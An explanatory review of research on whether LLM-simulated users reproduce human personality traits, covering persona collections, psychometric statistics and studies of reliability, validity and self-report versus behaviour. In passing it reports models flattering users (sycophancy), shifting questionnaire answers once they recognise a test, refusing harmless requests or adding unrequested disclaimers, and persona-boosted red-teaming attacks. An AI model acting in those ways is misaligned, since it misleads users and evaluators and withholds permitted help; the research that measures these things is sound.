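# How faithfully LLM-simulated users reproduce human personality traits in training data

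## What is a simulated user, and what would make its personality faithful?

A simulated user is a large language model playing the human side of a conversation, or answering questions as a particular person would. Companies that build AI assistants use simulated users where real ones are slow or expensive to recruit, and the resulting conversations, ratings and attacks now go into training and testing other models. The persona prompt, which describes the person to play, often includes a personality, on the assumption that a model told to be anxious or quarrelsome will write roughly what an anxious or quarrelsome person would. This assumption has to be tested, and the result can depend on what is measured, because a simulation can resemble people in some respects but not others.

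In an invented example, a developer wants a parcel company's assistant to cope with difficult customers, so she gives one model this persona prompt: "You are Dana, 41, a school caretaker. You are blunt, quick to find fault and slow to trust. You worry a lot, and small setbacks upset you. Your parcel is nine days late." A psychologist would describe Dana as low in agreeableness and high in neuroticism. The model opens with "Nine days. Did you lose it, or are you hoping I'll give up?" A second model, the assistant, apologises, finds the parcel in a depot and promises delivery on Friday. Dana replies, "The last one said Friday too. What happens to me if it doesn't come?"

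The persona prompt appears only in the hidden instructions of the model that plays Dana. The assistant receives only Dana's messages. A short program passes messages between the two models, stops after a set number of turns and saves the transcript. The transcript may then go into a training set, where the assistant's replies become examples to imitate. The developer may also ask the model playing Dana to rate the assistant from 1 to 5, or have a third model check whether the assistant followed company policy.

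Persona prompts in use follow much the same pattern. In *τ^τ-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for building AI agents, the prompt begins with fixed rules for playing a customer: write one message at a time, invent nothing, and give out information only as the agent asks for it. It then gives the persona, the reason for contact and the facts the customer knows. Some prompts are a few sentences long, while *DeepPersona*, a system for generating profiles, produces hundreds of attributes and about a megabyte of text per person.

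### Where simulated users enter model development

Personas first stood in for survey respondents, shoppers and website visitors. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues, 2026) traces how personas later came to be used in building language models, where they serve four purposes.

One use of simulated users is to write user turns for fine-tuning, the stage of training in which a model learns from example conversations. NVIDIA's *Designing Nemotron-Personas* describes how the company does this for its Nemotron models. One model receives a set of software tools and a persona and plays the user, while another plays the assistant that must use the tools. NVIDIA expects the user's goals, style and even patterns of frustration to follow from the attributes in the persona. *PersonaFactory* (2026) instead restyles existing user prompts with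 a bank of synthetic personas.

Simulated users also supply preferences, the judgements from which a model learns what people like in an answer. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) uses a small model, Qwen3 8B, to play such users. Its "Engaged" persona is an encouraging learner who gives only positive feedback, in one or two sentences, and accepts refusals without objection. The experimenters generate one preference per request and repeatedly update the model under study with the results. They deliberately chose a benign persona, which is clearly not a sample of the public. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) comes closer to attempting one. It samples 1,000 adult personas, uses their ages, occupations and regions as background, and elicits preferences through simulated interactions to train a proactive assistant.

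Personas widen the range of attacks in red-teaming, the deliberate search for inputs that make a model behave badly. Automated red-teaming tools often have a model rewrite a known attack prompt. *PersonaTeaming* (2026) adds a persona to the rewriting step. In its tests, attacks succeeded more often than with baseline methods, without reducing the variety of prompts.

The last job is to play the user in a multi-turn test. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) describes a widely used example, τ-bench, which has an airline and a retail version. A simulated customer asks for a refund or a changed flight, the agent under test works on a database, and a program checks whether the database ended in the right state. Safety tests can leave more to the model that plays the user. In Petri, an auditing tool described in Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, a tester supplies a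 paragraph describing a situation, and an "auditor" model invents the user, writes the assistant's instructions and conducts the conversation. Petri comes with more than 170 such paragraphs. One concerns a user in a manic episode and tests for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter a user at the expense of accuracy.

### Two collections of personas

Developers who need thousands of different simulated users rarely write them by hand. Many of these users come from two public collections, which treat personality very differently.

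Researchers at the Chinese company Tencent built PersonaHub by showing web pages to a language model and asking who would be likely to read, write, like or dislike each one (Ge, Chan and colleagues, 2024, *Scaling Synthetic Data Creation with 1,000,000,000 Personas*). For a clinical guideline on injections, the model suggested a paediatric nurse. Some people leave few traces on the web, so the researchers also asked who would have a close relationship with each persona, and repeated the question for six rounds. For the nurse, the model suggested a chronically ill child. They then removed near-duplicates, which left 1,015,863,523 personas of a sentence or two each. Tencent first released 200,000 of these, and in February 2025 added 370 million personas of experts.

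The example personas that Ge and colleagues print describe what people know and do, and contain almost nothing about temperament. That suits the original purpose, because a model asked to write a maths problem for a chemical kinetics researcher will write about reaction rates, and a different persona will yield a different problem. But when a developer uses the same one-line persona to simulate a user in conversation, the model has to fill in the personality itself.

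Nemotron-Personas specifies personality explicitly, using the Big Five, the standard description of personality in psychology. It places each person on five scales: openness (appetite for new ideas and experiences), conscientiousness (organisation and self-discipline), extraversion (social energy), agreeableness (cooperation and trust) and neuroticism (how readily someone becomes upset or worried). The scales are continuous, so a person is more or less extraverted rather than one of a fixed set of types.

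NVIDIA builds each record in four stages. First, a program draws five trait scores from a bell curve with an average of 50, so that about two-thirds of scores fall between 40 and 60. It turns each score into one of five labels, from "very low" to "very high", and each label into a stock description. For example, someone "very high" in openness becomes "Highly imaginative and intellectually curious". Second, a statistical model fitted to census tables and similar records supplies age, education, occupation, marital status and location in realistic combinations. Third, a language model writes the person's cultural background, skills, ambitions and hobbies, with instructions to let the personality show. Finally, a language model condenses everything into short portraits of the person as a worker, patient, traveller, cook and so on.

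NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Personas* collection now covers seven countries and about 53 million personas, but it counts each portrait of a person as a separate persona. *Nemotron-Personas* (2025) announced a first release of 100,000 records, with six portraits each, as 600,000 personas. The current collection page, also titled *Nemotron-Personas*, lists one million American records as six million personas. Each record gets one of five labels on each of five traits, so only 3,125 personality descriptions are possible. Scores of 65 and 80, for example, produce the same sentence. On average, 320 of the million American records share each description word for word.

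NVIDIA uses these personas for chat data, tool use and a dataset of requests that a model ought to refuse, and suggests them for red-teaming. It argues that demographically varied personas in the refusal data will help refusals generalise across real users. That holds only if the language model preserves the variety in what it generates. NVIDIA can choose the distribution of traits in the prompts, but this doesn't guarantee a similar distribution of behaviour in the output. Bhattacharyya and colleagues found that the personas of both collections clustered closely in a model's internal representations.

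### Measuring personality and comparing scores

Psychologists usually measure the Big Five with an inventory, a questionnaire whose items people rate on a fixed scale. *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) uses part of an inventory called the BFI-2. The BFI-2 divides each of the five traits into three narrower facets, so that agreeableness includes respectfulness, and extraversion includes assertiveness. Scores run from 1 to 5. Suppose Dana rates "I am polite to strangers" at 2 and "I start quarrels" at 4. A high rating on the second item indicates low agreeableness, so the scorer reverses it (6 − 4 = 2), and Dana's average is 2. Before relying on an inventory, psychologists check its reliability (whether scores are stable) and validity (whether it measures what it is meant to measure). Results from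 people on either check don't automatically apply to language models.

Three statistics recur in comparisons between simulated users and people. One is the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores spread around their average. If four people score 1, 2, 4 and 5, the average is 3 and the distances from it are −2, −1, 1 and 2. The squares of those distances average 2.5, and the standard deviation is the square root of that, about 1.58. NVIDIA's trait scores have a standard deviation of 10.

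Correlation measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together. For $n$ pairs of scores $x_i$ and $y_i$, with averages $m_x$ and $m_y$ and standard deviations $s_x$ and $s_y$, the usual version, Pearson's $r$, is

$$r = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\frac{x_i-m_x}{s_x}\right)\left(\frac{y_i-m_y}{s_y}\right)$$

Pearson's $r$ runs from −1 (one set falls exactly as the other rises) through 0 (no straight-line relation) to 1. It ignores both the average and the spread. If simulated versions of the same four people score 2.5, 2.75, 3.25 and 3.5, the correlation is a perfect 1, although the spread is only a quarter of the human one. Zhang and colleagues therefore also report Lin's concordance coefficient, which is lower when the averages or spreads differ. For this simulation, it is 0.47.

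Cohen's *d* expresses the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations. If human customers who received help average 3.5 for politeness, those who were refused average 3.0, and each group has a standard deviation of 1, then *d* is 0.5. If simulated customers have the same averages but a standard deviation of 0.25, their *d* is 2. A high *d* can therefore result from averages that are too far apart or from too little variation within each group.

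### Standards of faithfulness

In *Item-Mean Surrogates*, Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) distinguish three levels at which simulated answers can match human ones. Average fidelity, the loosest, requires the mean simulated answer to a question to equal the mean human answer. Distributional fidelity also requires the distribution of simulated answers to have the same spread and shape as the human distribution. Individual fidelity requires each simulated person to match the particular human the persona is based on. Ahn and colleagues note that shuffling the simulated answers among the participants leaves the first two levels unchanged but destroys individual fidelity.

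A further standard is effect fidelity, which means that an event, such as a refusal or a persuasive message, shifts simulated users by as much as it shifts real ones. The table below shows invented politeness ratings, from 1 to 5, for four people's messages, first in ordinary conversation and then after the assistant refuses a request.

| | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Dev | Average | Standard deviation | Correlation with real people | Average after refusal |
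|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 1.58 | – | 2 |
| Flat simulation | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | undefined | 2 |
| Shuffled simulation | 4 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 1.58 | 0 | 2 |
| Static simulation | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 1.58 | 1 | 3 |

The flat simulation gets the average right but has no variety. The shuffled simulation has the right variety but assigns it to the wrong people. The static simulation reproduces every person but doesn't react when the assistant refuses, whereas real users become a full point less polite. Effect fidelity is not simply the highest level of fidelity, since even the flat simulation, the crudest of the three, gets the average reaction exactly right.

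Research has concentrated on the loosest standard. According to *Mind the Gaps* (2026), early work on "silicon samples" matched the opinions of whole subgroups rather than individuals. Ahn and colleagues reviewed 52 empirical papers that use simulated answers: 35 tested only averages, 11 tested distributions, and six compared predictions with each participant's own answers to several questions. Even those six used measures such as average error, on which a simulation can do well even if it predicts the same answer for every participant.

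Realistic answers are also weak evidence of realistic reactions. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, had three language models simulate 59,508 participants from 62 countries in an experiment on climate messages. The models' predictions of people's answers were off by 24 to 26 points on a 100-point scale, hardly worse than simple regression models, which were off by 23 to 24. But the language models' estimates of the messages' effects were off by about 9 points, twice the regressions' error. The prompt that produced the closest match to individual answers also made the estimated effects less accurate in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. The three language models were small and are now old, so the sizes of these errors may not apply to current models.

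The arithmetic behind the mismatch still applies here. If a message moves people from 60 to 62, a simulation that goes from 70 to 72 gets the effect right even though it is ten points too high both times, while one that stays at 61 shows no effect even though it is only one point off each time.

A simulated user's behaviour should also match its self-report, which is a separate requirement. The four users in the flat simulation could score 1, 2, 4 and 5 on an agreeableness inventory, as their persona prompts specify, and still write equally polite messages. Zhang and colleagues test for this match by having a persona describe itself on an inventory, then choose between options in set situations and write free answers.

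In *Imperfectly Imperfect*, Weatherhead, Belbasis and colleagues (2026) compared simulated populations with 473 adults. The simulated Big Five questionnaire scores came fairly close to the human distribution. But on puzzles with a tempting wrong answer (how much dirt is in a hole three feet deep, wide and long?), every persona played by Claude Sonnet 4.6 got full marks, even those prompted to be unreflective, while fewer than one in ten people did. Weatherhead and colleagues also ask whether traits go together in the simulation as they do in people, which checking one trait at a time would not show.

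Few datasets need all of these kinds of fidelity. For PersonaHub's maths problems, a variety of topics is enough, and it hardly matters whether a real chemist would have asked the question written for a chemist persona. User turns for fine-tuning should show roughly the same spread of behaviour as real users, but no simulated user has to match a particular person. Individual fidelity is necessary when an assistant learns one person's habits from a digital twin, a simulated user built from data about that person. Preference data depends most on effect fidelity, because the model learns from the difference between a user's reactions to two answers. If simulated users overrate every answer by the same small amount, the ranking of answers stays the same.

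In red-teaming and safety tests, how faithful a simulated user's personality must be depends on what the developer wants to conclude. A single successful attack exposes a real weakness, even if no human would have phrased it that way. Claiming that an assistant fails one user in a thousand requires much more faithful simulation. The simulated users must be hostile, anxious or gullible about as often as real ones, and must change course when the assistant's replies would make a real person do so.

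## Do persona-prompted models pass personality tests made for people?

The easiest way to check whether a model can play Dana is to give it her persona prompt and have it complete a personality inventory. The model passes if it scores low on agreeableness and high on neuroticism, as Dana should. Large models usually pass, and some researchers have concluded that language models can take on measurable personalities. Psychologists would want more evidence before accepting such scores from people, and some of their standard checks are less informative when a language model takes the test.

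### Reliability and validity

To check an inventory's reliability, researchers usually look at whether the items for one trait rise and fall together across respondents, and the most common measure of this is Cronbach's alpha. For $k$ items,

$$\alpha=\frac{k}{k-1}\left(1-\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sigma_i^2}{\sigma_T^2}\right)$$

where $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance (the square of the standard deviation) of the answers to item $i$, and $\sigma_T^2$ is the variance of the respondents' totals. Suppose four people answer three agreeableness items, and the scorer has already recoded any reversed ones:

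| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Ben | 2 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| Chloe | 4 | 3 | 4 | 11 |
| Dev | 5 | 5 | 4 | 14 |
| Variance | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 14.5 |

The item variances add up to 5.5, so alpha is 3/2 × (1 − 5.5/14.5), or 0.93. If the items were unrelated, the totals would have a variance of 5.5, and alpha would be 0. By convention, an alpha of 0.7 is adequate.

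Items can correlate with one another without measuring the intended trait, so psychologists check validity separately. Convergent validity means that two inventories give similar results for the same trait, so people who score high on extraversion in one also do so in the other. Discriminant validity means that extraversion scores in the first inventory correlate much less with the second inventory's scores for different traits, such as agreeableness. Criterion validity means that scores correlate with other characteristics as theory predicts. For example, agreeable people tend to score low on aggression.

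### The case that large models pass

Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues ran all of these checks on 18 models in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023). *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the work in 2025 as *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*.

Calculating correlations requires many respondents, and a model without a persona counts as only one. So the team combined 50 short biographies with five ways of introducing an item and five ways of wording the answer scale, which made 1,250 simulated respondents per model. The biographies came from a dialogue dataset and mostly describe hobbies, jobs and families. For example, one describes someone who gardens, travels, takes photographs and bakes pies.

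Each respondent rated 419 items, including 300 from the IPIP-NEO, a long Big Five inventory, and 44 from the shorter Big Five Inventory (BFI). The rest came from 11 scales for outside criteria: positive and negative emotion, four forms of aggression, three values and two kinds of creative self-belief. The team gave the model each item separately and recorded the answer to which it assigned the highest probability.

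The table shows some of the results. The third column gives the average correlation between the two inventories' scores for the same trait. The last column shows how far that correlation exceeds the average correlation between different traits, ignoring signs. Instruction tuning is the part of post-training in which a model learns to follow instructions.

| Model | Instruction-tuned | Same trait, two inventories | Margin over different traits |
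|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 62B | no | 0.05 | −0.24 |
| Flan-PaLM 8B | yes | 0.69 | 0.23 |
| Flan-PaLM 62B | yes | 0.87 | 0.41 |
| Flan-PaLM 540B | yes | 0.90 | 0.51 |
| Llama 2 70B | no | 0.00 | −0.02 |
| Llama 2-Chat 7B | yes | 0.59 | 0.15 |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | yes | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | yes | 0.84 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o | yes | 0.90 | 0.48 |

Instruction tuning made the largest difference to reliability. PaLM 62B had alphas between −0.55 and 0.67, while its instruction-tuned counterpart had alphas in the mid to high 0.90s. Among instruction-tuned models, larger ones were generally more reliable. Criterion validity also improved with instruction tuning and, less consistently, with size. In Flan-PaLM 540B, conscientiousness correlated with valuing achievement (0.74), conformity (0.73) and security (0.59), the three values associated with conscientiousness in people.

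Discriminant validity was the weakest result. Serapio-García and colleagues required an average margin of at least 0.40, and only five of the 18 models reached it. Even for GPT-4o, the figures imply an average correlation of about 0.42 between different traits, whereas in people the Big Five are only weakly correlated.

The team then tried to set the models' traits through prompts. They took a standard list of adjectives with opposites, such as "silent" and "talkative", and matched them to the traits and narrower facets that the IPIP-NEO measures. They added more where a facet had too few, bringing the total to 104. Qualifiers such as "a bit" and "extremely" gave nine levels of each trait. In eleven of the twelve models tested, scores rose closely in step with the prompted level. Between the lowest and highest levels, Flan-PaLM 540B's median score moved by 3.67 points out of a possible 4,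 while Mistral 7B Instruct's moved by only 0.78.

Setting all five traits at once was harder than setting one. Flan-PaLM 8B's agreeableness ranged from 2.37 to 4.12 when the prompt specified only that trait, but only from 2.88 to 3.52 when it specified all five. Prompting with personas in the style of Nemotron-Personas is closer to the harder task, because they describe all five traits. The largest models, Flan-PaLM 540B and GPT-4o, did better, with each trait still moving by at least 2.5 points on average.

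Finally, four models wrote social media posts from the same prompts, and an existing tool for judging personality from text rated the posts. Inventory scores and ratings of the posts correlated at 0.67 on average, compared with 0.38 in earlier research on people. Serapio-García and colleagues take this as evidence that the inventory predicts what a model writes. But a correlation so far above the human one is also a difference from people. A person's posts depend on mood, audience and the events of the day, while the same adjectives drove both the models' inventory answers and their posts.

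All 18 models are now old. The newest, GPT-4o, dates from 2024 and is several generations behind current models.

### Question order, wording and yes-saying

Showing each item on its own prevents earlier answers from influencing later ones. *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements* (Tosato, Helbling and colleagues, 2026) instead asked the questions one after another and, in most runs, kept the earlier questions and answers in view. Using their testing framework, PERSIST, the researchers collected more than two million responses from 25 open models with 1 billion to 685 billion parameters. They gave the models the BFI and a 27-item inventory of socially aversive traits, in 250 random orders and with 100 paraphrases of each question.

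For most of these tests, the models always gave their most probable answer, so random word choice could not explain the variation. Yet even in models with more than 400 billion parameters, answers to the same question had a standard deviation above 0.3 on a five-point scale. Smaller models varied more. Paraphrasing significantly increased variation only in the four models above 50 billion parameters. Including the conversation history made small models much less stable, and reasoning before answering usually increased variation too.

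Persona prompts had mixed effects on consistency. A Buddhist monk persona answered more consistently than the ordinary assistant, and a persona with schizophrenia answered less consistently. Answers also remained unstable when Tosato and colleagues replaced items about human experience with equivalents suited to a language model.

A standard deviation of 0.3 on one question has a smaller effect on a trait score, because the BFI averages at least eight items per trait and independent errors partly cancel. Changes in order are a bigger problem when they push several items in the same direction. Zhang and colleagues reduce this error by giving each simulated user the same questionnaire five times in shuffled order and taking the median. Most of their facet scores varied little between rounds, but one differed by 2.67 points on a scale where the largest possible difference is 4, so giving the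 questionnaire only once could produce a very inaccurate score for such a user.

Sensitivity to wording also differs between newer models. In *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026), rewording the instructions changed the scores of GPT-5.4 and its smaller version relatively little. Other models' scores changed more, sometimes mainly in one language.

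Unstable answers tend to lower reliability, so researchers have a chance of noticing them. A steady preference for high or low numbers can raise it. Suppose one simulated user rates every item 2 and another rates every item 4. On an inventory with no reversed items, alpha is a perfect 1, and the two appear to have very different personalities. If half the items are reversed, both users get the same total.

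Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, separated this habit from the trait itself. Let $F$ be a respondent's average rating on ordinary items and $R$ the average on reversed items before recoding. On a scale from 1 to 5,

$$\text{trait}=3+\frac{F-R}{2},\qquad \text{bias}=\frac{F+R}{2}-3$$

A respondent who averages 4 out of 5 both on items like "I worry about things" and on reversed items like "I keep my cool" gets a neuroticism score of 3, the midpoint, and has a bias of 1 toward agreeing. This bias accounted for 81–90% of the differences on the Big Five among 56 models, compared with 9–16% among 20,993 people. The models' consistency between items (alpha) reached 0.85 to 0.96 on instruments with few or no reversed items, but fell to almost nothing on those with equal numbers of regular and reversed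 items. More capable models had less bias, but still more than the average person.

Meyer and colleagues tested models without personas, so their percentages describe differences between models, not between the characters one model plays. Yes-saying also can't explain the high alphas in Flan-PaLM, because 40% to 60% of the IPIP-NEO's items for each trait are reversed. The finding still undermines reliability claims based on inventories with mostly unreversed items.

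### Models that recognise the test

People often skew their answers to look good. *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (Salecha, Ireland and colleagues, 2024) reports the same tendency in an earlier generation of models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3. The researchers gave models a 100-item Big Five inventory in batches of different sizes, starting a new session for each batch. When GPT-4 saw 20 questions at a time instead of one, its scores moved towards the desirable end of every trait, by an average of 1.2 human standard deviations. Neuroticism, for example, fell from 2.87 to 2.02.

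The likely reason is that more questions made the purpose obvious. When shown five questions, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified them as part of a personality survey more than 90% of the time. Telling GPT-4 that it was taking one had about the same effect as showing it five questions. Paraphrasing the items did not reduce the shift. Reversing all of them roughly halved it, so a habit of agreeing cannot fully explain it.

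Salecha and colleagues also tested models without personas. If the same shift affected Dana, it would raise her agreeableness score by about three-quarters of a point, and the developer might wrongly conclude that the persona prompt had failed.

Models can give unflattering answers when those answers suit the situation described in the prompt. In *Faking Good and Faking Bad in LLMs*, Popa, Cola and colleagues (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-4.1 and Grok 4.3, on Machiavellianism (calculated manipulation), narcissism and psychopathy, using about 1,000 multiple-choice questions per trait, set in everyday situations. Compared with a baseline prompt that promised answers were private, most models scored lower on Machiavellianism and narcissism when the prompt described an assessment for a job at a psychological treatment centre. These scores mostly rose, though less consistently, when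 the job was to lead a restructuring that would hurt employees. Psychopathy scores followed no clear pattern in the restructuring condition.

None of these prompts included instructions on how to answer. When Popa and colleagues explicitly asked for a ruthless profile, Machiavellianism and narcissism rose by more than 70 percentage points in most models. GPT-4.1 was a partial exception. Under explicit instructions, between 37% and 61% of its answers were missing or filtered, especially when the researchers asked it to feign severe impairment for a court.

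Human job applicants also fake their answers on personality tests, so this sensitivity is not in itself unrealistic. For a developer, though, it means that a persona's test results may not carry over to other situations. Dana may come across differently in a psychological assessment than when asking about a parcel.

### Do the items measure the same thing?

Comparing a simulated user's score with a person's makes sense only if the items relate to the trait in the same way for both. Psychologists call this measurement invariance and test it in increasingly strict steps. Configural invariance requires items to group into the same traits in both populations. Metric invariance also requires each item's loading, the strength of its link to the trait, to be the same in both. Scalar invariance further requires respondents with the same level of a trait to give the same average answer to each item,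 whichever population they belong to. Without scalar invariance, a difference in average scores may come from the questionnaire rather than a difference in the trait.

Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 answer the BFI-2 as 100 different personas. In people, the test's items form five clear blocks, one for each trait, but none of the LLMs reproduced these blocks under any of the prompts. GPT-4's alphas averaged at least 0.90, but the five-trait model scored at most 0.58 on a standard index of fit, where 0.95 is acceptable. Petrov, Serapio-García and Rentfrow (2024), in *Limited Ability of LLMs to Simulate Human Psychological Behaviours*, tried two styles of persona prompt on OpenAI models and also failed to recover the Big Five.

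These failures need some qualification. Sühr and colleagues' personas consisted of short statements such as "I love to hike", which reveal little about temperament. The human answers the researchers used for comparison also missed the cutoff for fit, scoring 0.71.

Newer models with more information do better on the loosest requirement, that test items form the same groups as they do in people. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, Zhang and Ma (2026) built digital twins from real people's survey responses and compared how the Big Five items clustered in the twins and in people. In one of their datasets, Gemma 4 31B reproduced the expected five groups whatever information it received, while three other models did so only with some inputs. But no model achieved metric invariance. More than half the items had significantly different loadings, often stronger in the twins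 than in people.

Bai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality*, argue that this standard is too strict because human populations often fail it too. To meet it, a simulation would have to resemble one group of people more closely than different groups of people resemble each other. They prefer measures that show gradual improvement, such as whether traits change with age in a simulated population as they do in a real one.

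The objection is strongest for scalar invariance. *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures*, a review of personality scales, found that scales most often failed the scalar test, but a considerable majority passed the configural and metric tests. *The Big Five and Big Two personality factors in Mongolia* cites a short Big Five questionnaire that showed the same pattern across 19 countries. So digital twins fail a test that many comparisons between groups of people pass.

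*Exploratory Graph Analysis Failed to Reproduce the Hypothesized Functional Zoning Framework* summarises surveys of 94,751 people in 23 low- and middle-income countries, where common personality questions often failed to measure the intended traits. This weakens the case that non-invariance is peculiar to machines, but it doesn't make the twins' scores comparable with those of the people they represent, as they must be for a developer to check one against the other.

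### When the prompt contains the answers

A more basic problem with personas built from trait adjectives is that a model can match the adjectives to the test items. If a prompt describes someone as "extremely anxious", the model can answer the item "I worry about things" correctly from the link between anxiety and worry, without any broader representation of how such a person would behave.

Serapio-García and colleagues' shaping experiment has this structure, since they matched the adjectives to the same facets they then scored. They suggest that the abilities behind language understanding and instruction following also help models emulate personality. The prompts overlap less with the test in their earlier validity checks, because the biographies used there contained few trait words. But the two inventories and the outside scales overlap in meaning, so a model that understands the items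 could produce many of the expected correlations.

*MindShift* (2025) added prompts designed to raise or lower models' scores on the MMPI, a clinical personality inventory. In large instruction-tuned models, the scores moved in the expected direction 95–100% of the time. The paper takes this as evidence that the inventory measures the intended traits. That reasoning is circular, because a model that merely matched the wording of prompts and items would produce the same result.

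In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) tested how much obvious wording contributes by rewriting the BFI's items to hide the trait while keeping the intended meaning. "Is talkative" became "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say". In eight open models without personas, the five traits explained 49% of the variation in scores on the original items and 24% on the rewritten ones. Random grouping would explain about 9%, so obvious wording accounted for much of the apparent structure, but not all of it.

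A fairer test keeps the answers out of the prompt, so that a model can't pass just by matching an adjective to its synonym. In *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (2026), the experimenters gave models a real person's answers to one questionnaire and asked for that person's answers to six others. They did this for 272 people, using each of the seven questionnaires in turn as the source. If the models had mainly copied, the relations between traits should have been closest to those in the human data when both traits came from the questionnaire in the prompt. They were not systematically closer, which suggests that the models were inferring one trait from another.

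Dana's low agreeableness score shows that the model can turn her description into ratings, so an inventory can help catch a persona prompt that isn't working. The score deserves more trust if it holds across several question orders and if the inventory balances reversed items and has none that paraphrase the prompt. Even then, it can't establish that simulated customers differ from one another as real customers do, or that Dana will stay difficult when the assistant apologises. Song and colleagues found that questionnaire scores poorly predict which replies a model favours in everyday conversation.

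## Do simulated users act as their stated personality predicts?

A developer who makes Dana disagreeable wants her to write quarrelsome messages, so a questionnaire score is useful only if it predicts them. Some tools are built on the assumption that it does. *AgentWorld* (2026), a system for testing AI agents that search for information, gives each simulated user a score from 0 to 1 on every Big Five trait. A team that wants to try its agent on difficult users can set their average agreeableness to 0.2. Researchers have tested in several ways whether models behave as their scores suggest, and the results seem to conflict.

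### How well traits predict behaviour in people

In people, personality only weakly predicts any single action. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026), Kocielnik, Han and colleagues note that correlations between a broad trait and a specific behaviour rarely exceed 0.20. A correlation of 0.20 means the trait accounts for 4% of the variation in the behaviour. If disagreeableness correlated at 0.20 with complaining, about 56 in 100 people who are more disagreeable than average would also complain more than average, compared with 50 if the two were unrelated.

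Outcomes that build up over years are not much easier to predict. All five traits together correlate at about 0.23 with educational attainment and 0.20 with pay, according to figures in *Intelligence, Personality, and the Prediction of Life Outcomes*. Personality sometimes predicts broad categories of behaviour better. *The Relationship Between the Big Five Personality Model and Innovation Behavior*, a meta-analysis, reports a correlation with innovation of 0.41 for openness but only 0.12 for agreeableness. The situation also matters. *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal* (2026) describes a 2011 experiment in which Lönnqvist and colleagues had people play the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game where each player gains by betraying the other. Personality predicted people's choices only when they played for real rewards.

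A faithful population of simulated users should therefore show a weak relationship between stated personality and behavior, in the direction the personality predicts. The simulation is wrong if every disagreeable user quarrels at every opportunity, or if disagreeable users quarrel no more than other users.

### Models without a persona

Much of the evidence against self-reports comes from models that were not given a persona. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik et al., 2025) tested 18 models: six small base models (pretrained only), their post-trained versions, and six large post-trained models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen3 235B. The models completed the BFI and a questionnaire on self-regulation, the ability to control impulses and pursue goals. Each model answered every item 27 times under varied settings, with minimal instructions such as "You are a helpful assistant".

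Post-training made the small models' questionnaire answers look more like those of people with a settled personality. Post-trained versions rated themselves as more open, more agreeable and less neurotic than their base versions did, and their scores varied less between runs on every trait except agreeableness. Their traits were also related to each other more as they are in people. Self-regulation rose with conscientiousness and fell with neuroticism, whereas the base models showed only the link with conscientiousness.

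Han and colleagues then gave the 12 post-trained models four tasks adapted from psychology. In a card game, the model chose how many of 32 face-down cards to turn over, where a bad card would deduct points and end the game. In a test of stereotyping, it assigned words such as "peace" and "violence" to one of two social groups. It also answered factual questions and rated its confidence twice, which gave measures of overconfidence and inconsistency. To measure sycophancy, the researchers asked the model for a yes or no on a moral dilemma, then presented the dilemma again with a user arguing for the opposite answer, and recorded whether the model switched.

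Most links between a trait and a behaviour had an expected direction, based on earlier research on people. In the models, only about 24% of the links were statistically significant, and 52% of those ran in the expected direction, where chance would give 50%. Larger models did somewhat better. Counting non-significant links too, 68% of GPT-4o's and 82% of Qwen3 235B's ran in the expected direction, but only Qwen's result was clearly above chance. Even the most plausible link changed direction with model size. Higher self-rated agreeableness went with more sycophancy in the large models, as it does in people, but with less in the small ones.

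It is hard to test whether stated personality predicts behavior in a model without a persona, because the model describes itself in much the same way each time. With so little variation in its traits, a link as weak as the one in humans would be hard to detect. The Big Five might also be the wrong traits to measure in a model, since psychologists developed them to describe people.

For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 questionnaire items about things chatbots do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers nobody asked for. Twenty-five models answered each item 30 times. Their answers grouped into five traits (responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity), each with an alpha of at least 0.93. Contreras also collected 2,500 of the models' replies to everyday user prompts, and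 151 people rated a sample of them on the same five traits.

The average correlation between self-report and human rating was 0.09. The ratings were reliable enough to allow correlations of 0.55 to 0.78, depending on the trait, so noise in them can't account for this. People agreed most about which models were guarded, yet the correlation between self-rated guardedness and their ratings was −0.14. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, rated itself slightly less guarded than average, while people rated it much more guarded than average. Verbosity was a partial exception at 0.40, but that figure is uncertain because there were only 25 models. Self-rated verbosity also barely predicted how many words a model wrote (0.12).

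Self-ratings can fail to predict behaviour even when the questions closely match the behaviour being tested. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) turned questionnaire statements directly into scenarios that required a choice. Across 25 models and four traits, a model's self-rating often failed to predict how it ranked against the other models in scenarios built from the same statements.

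### Giving the model a personality

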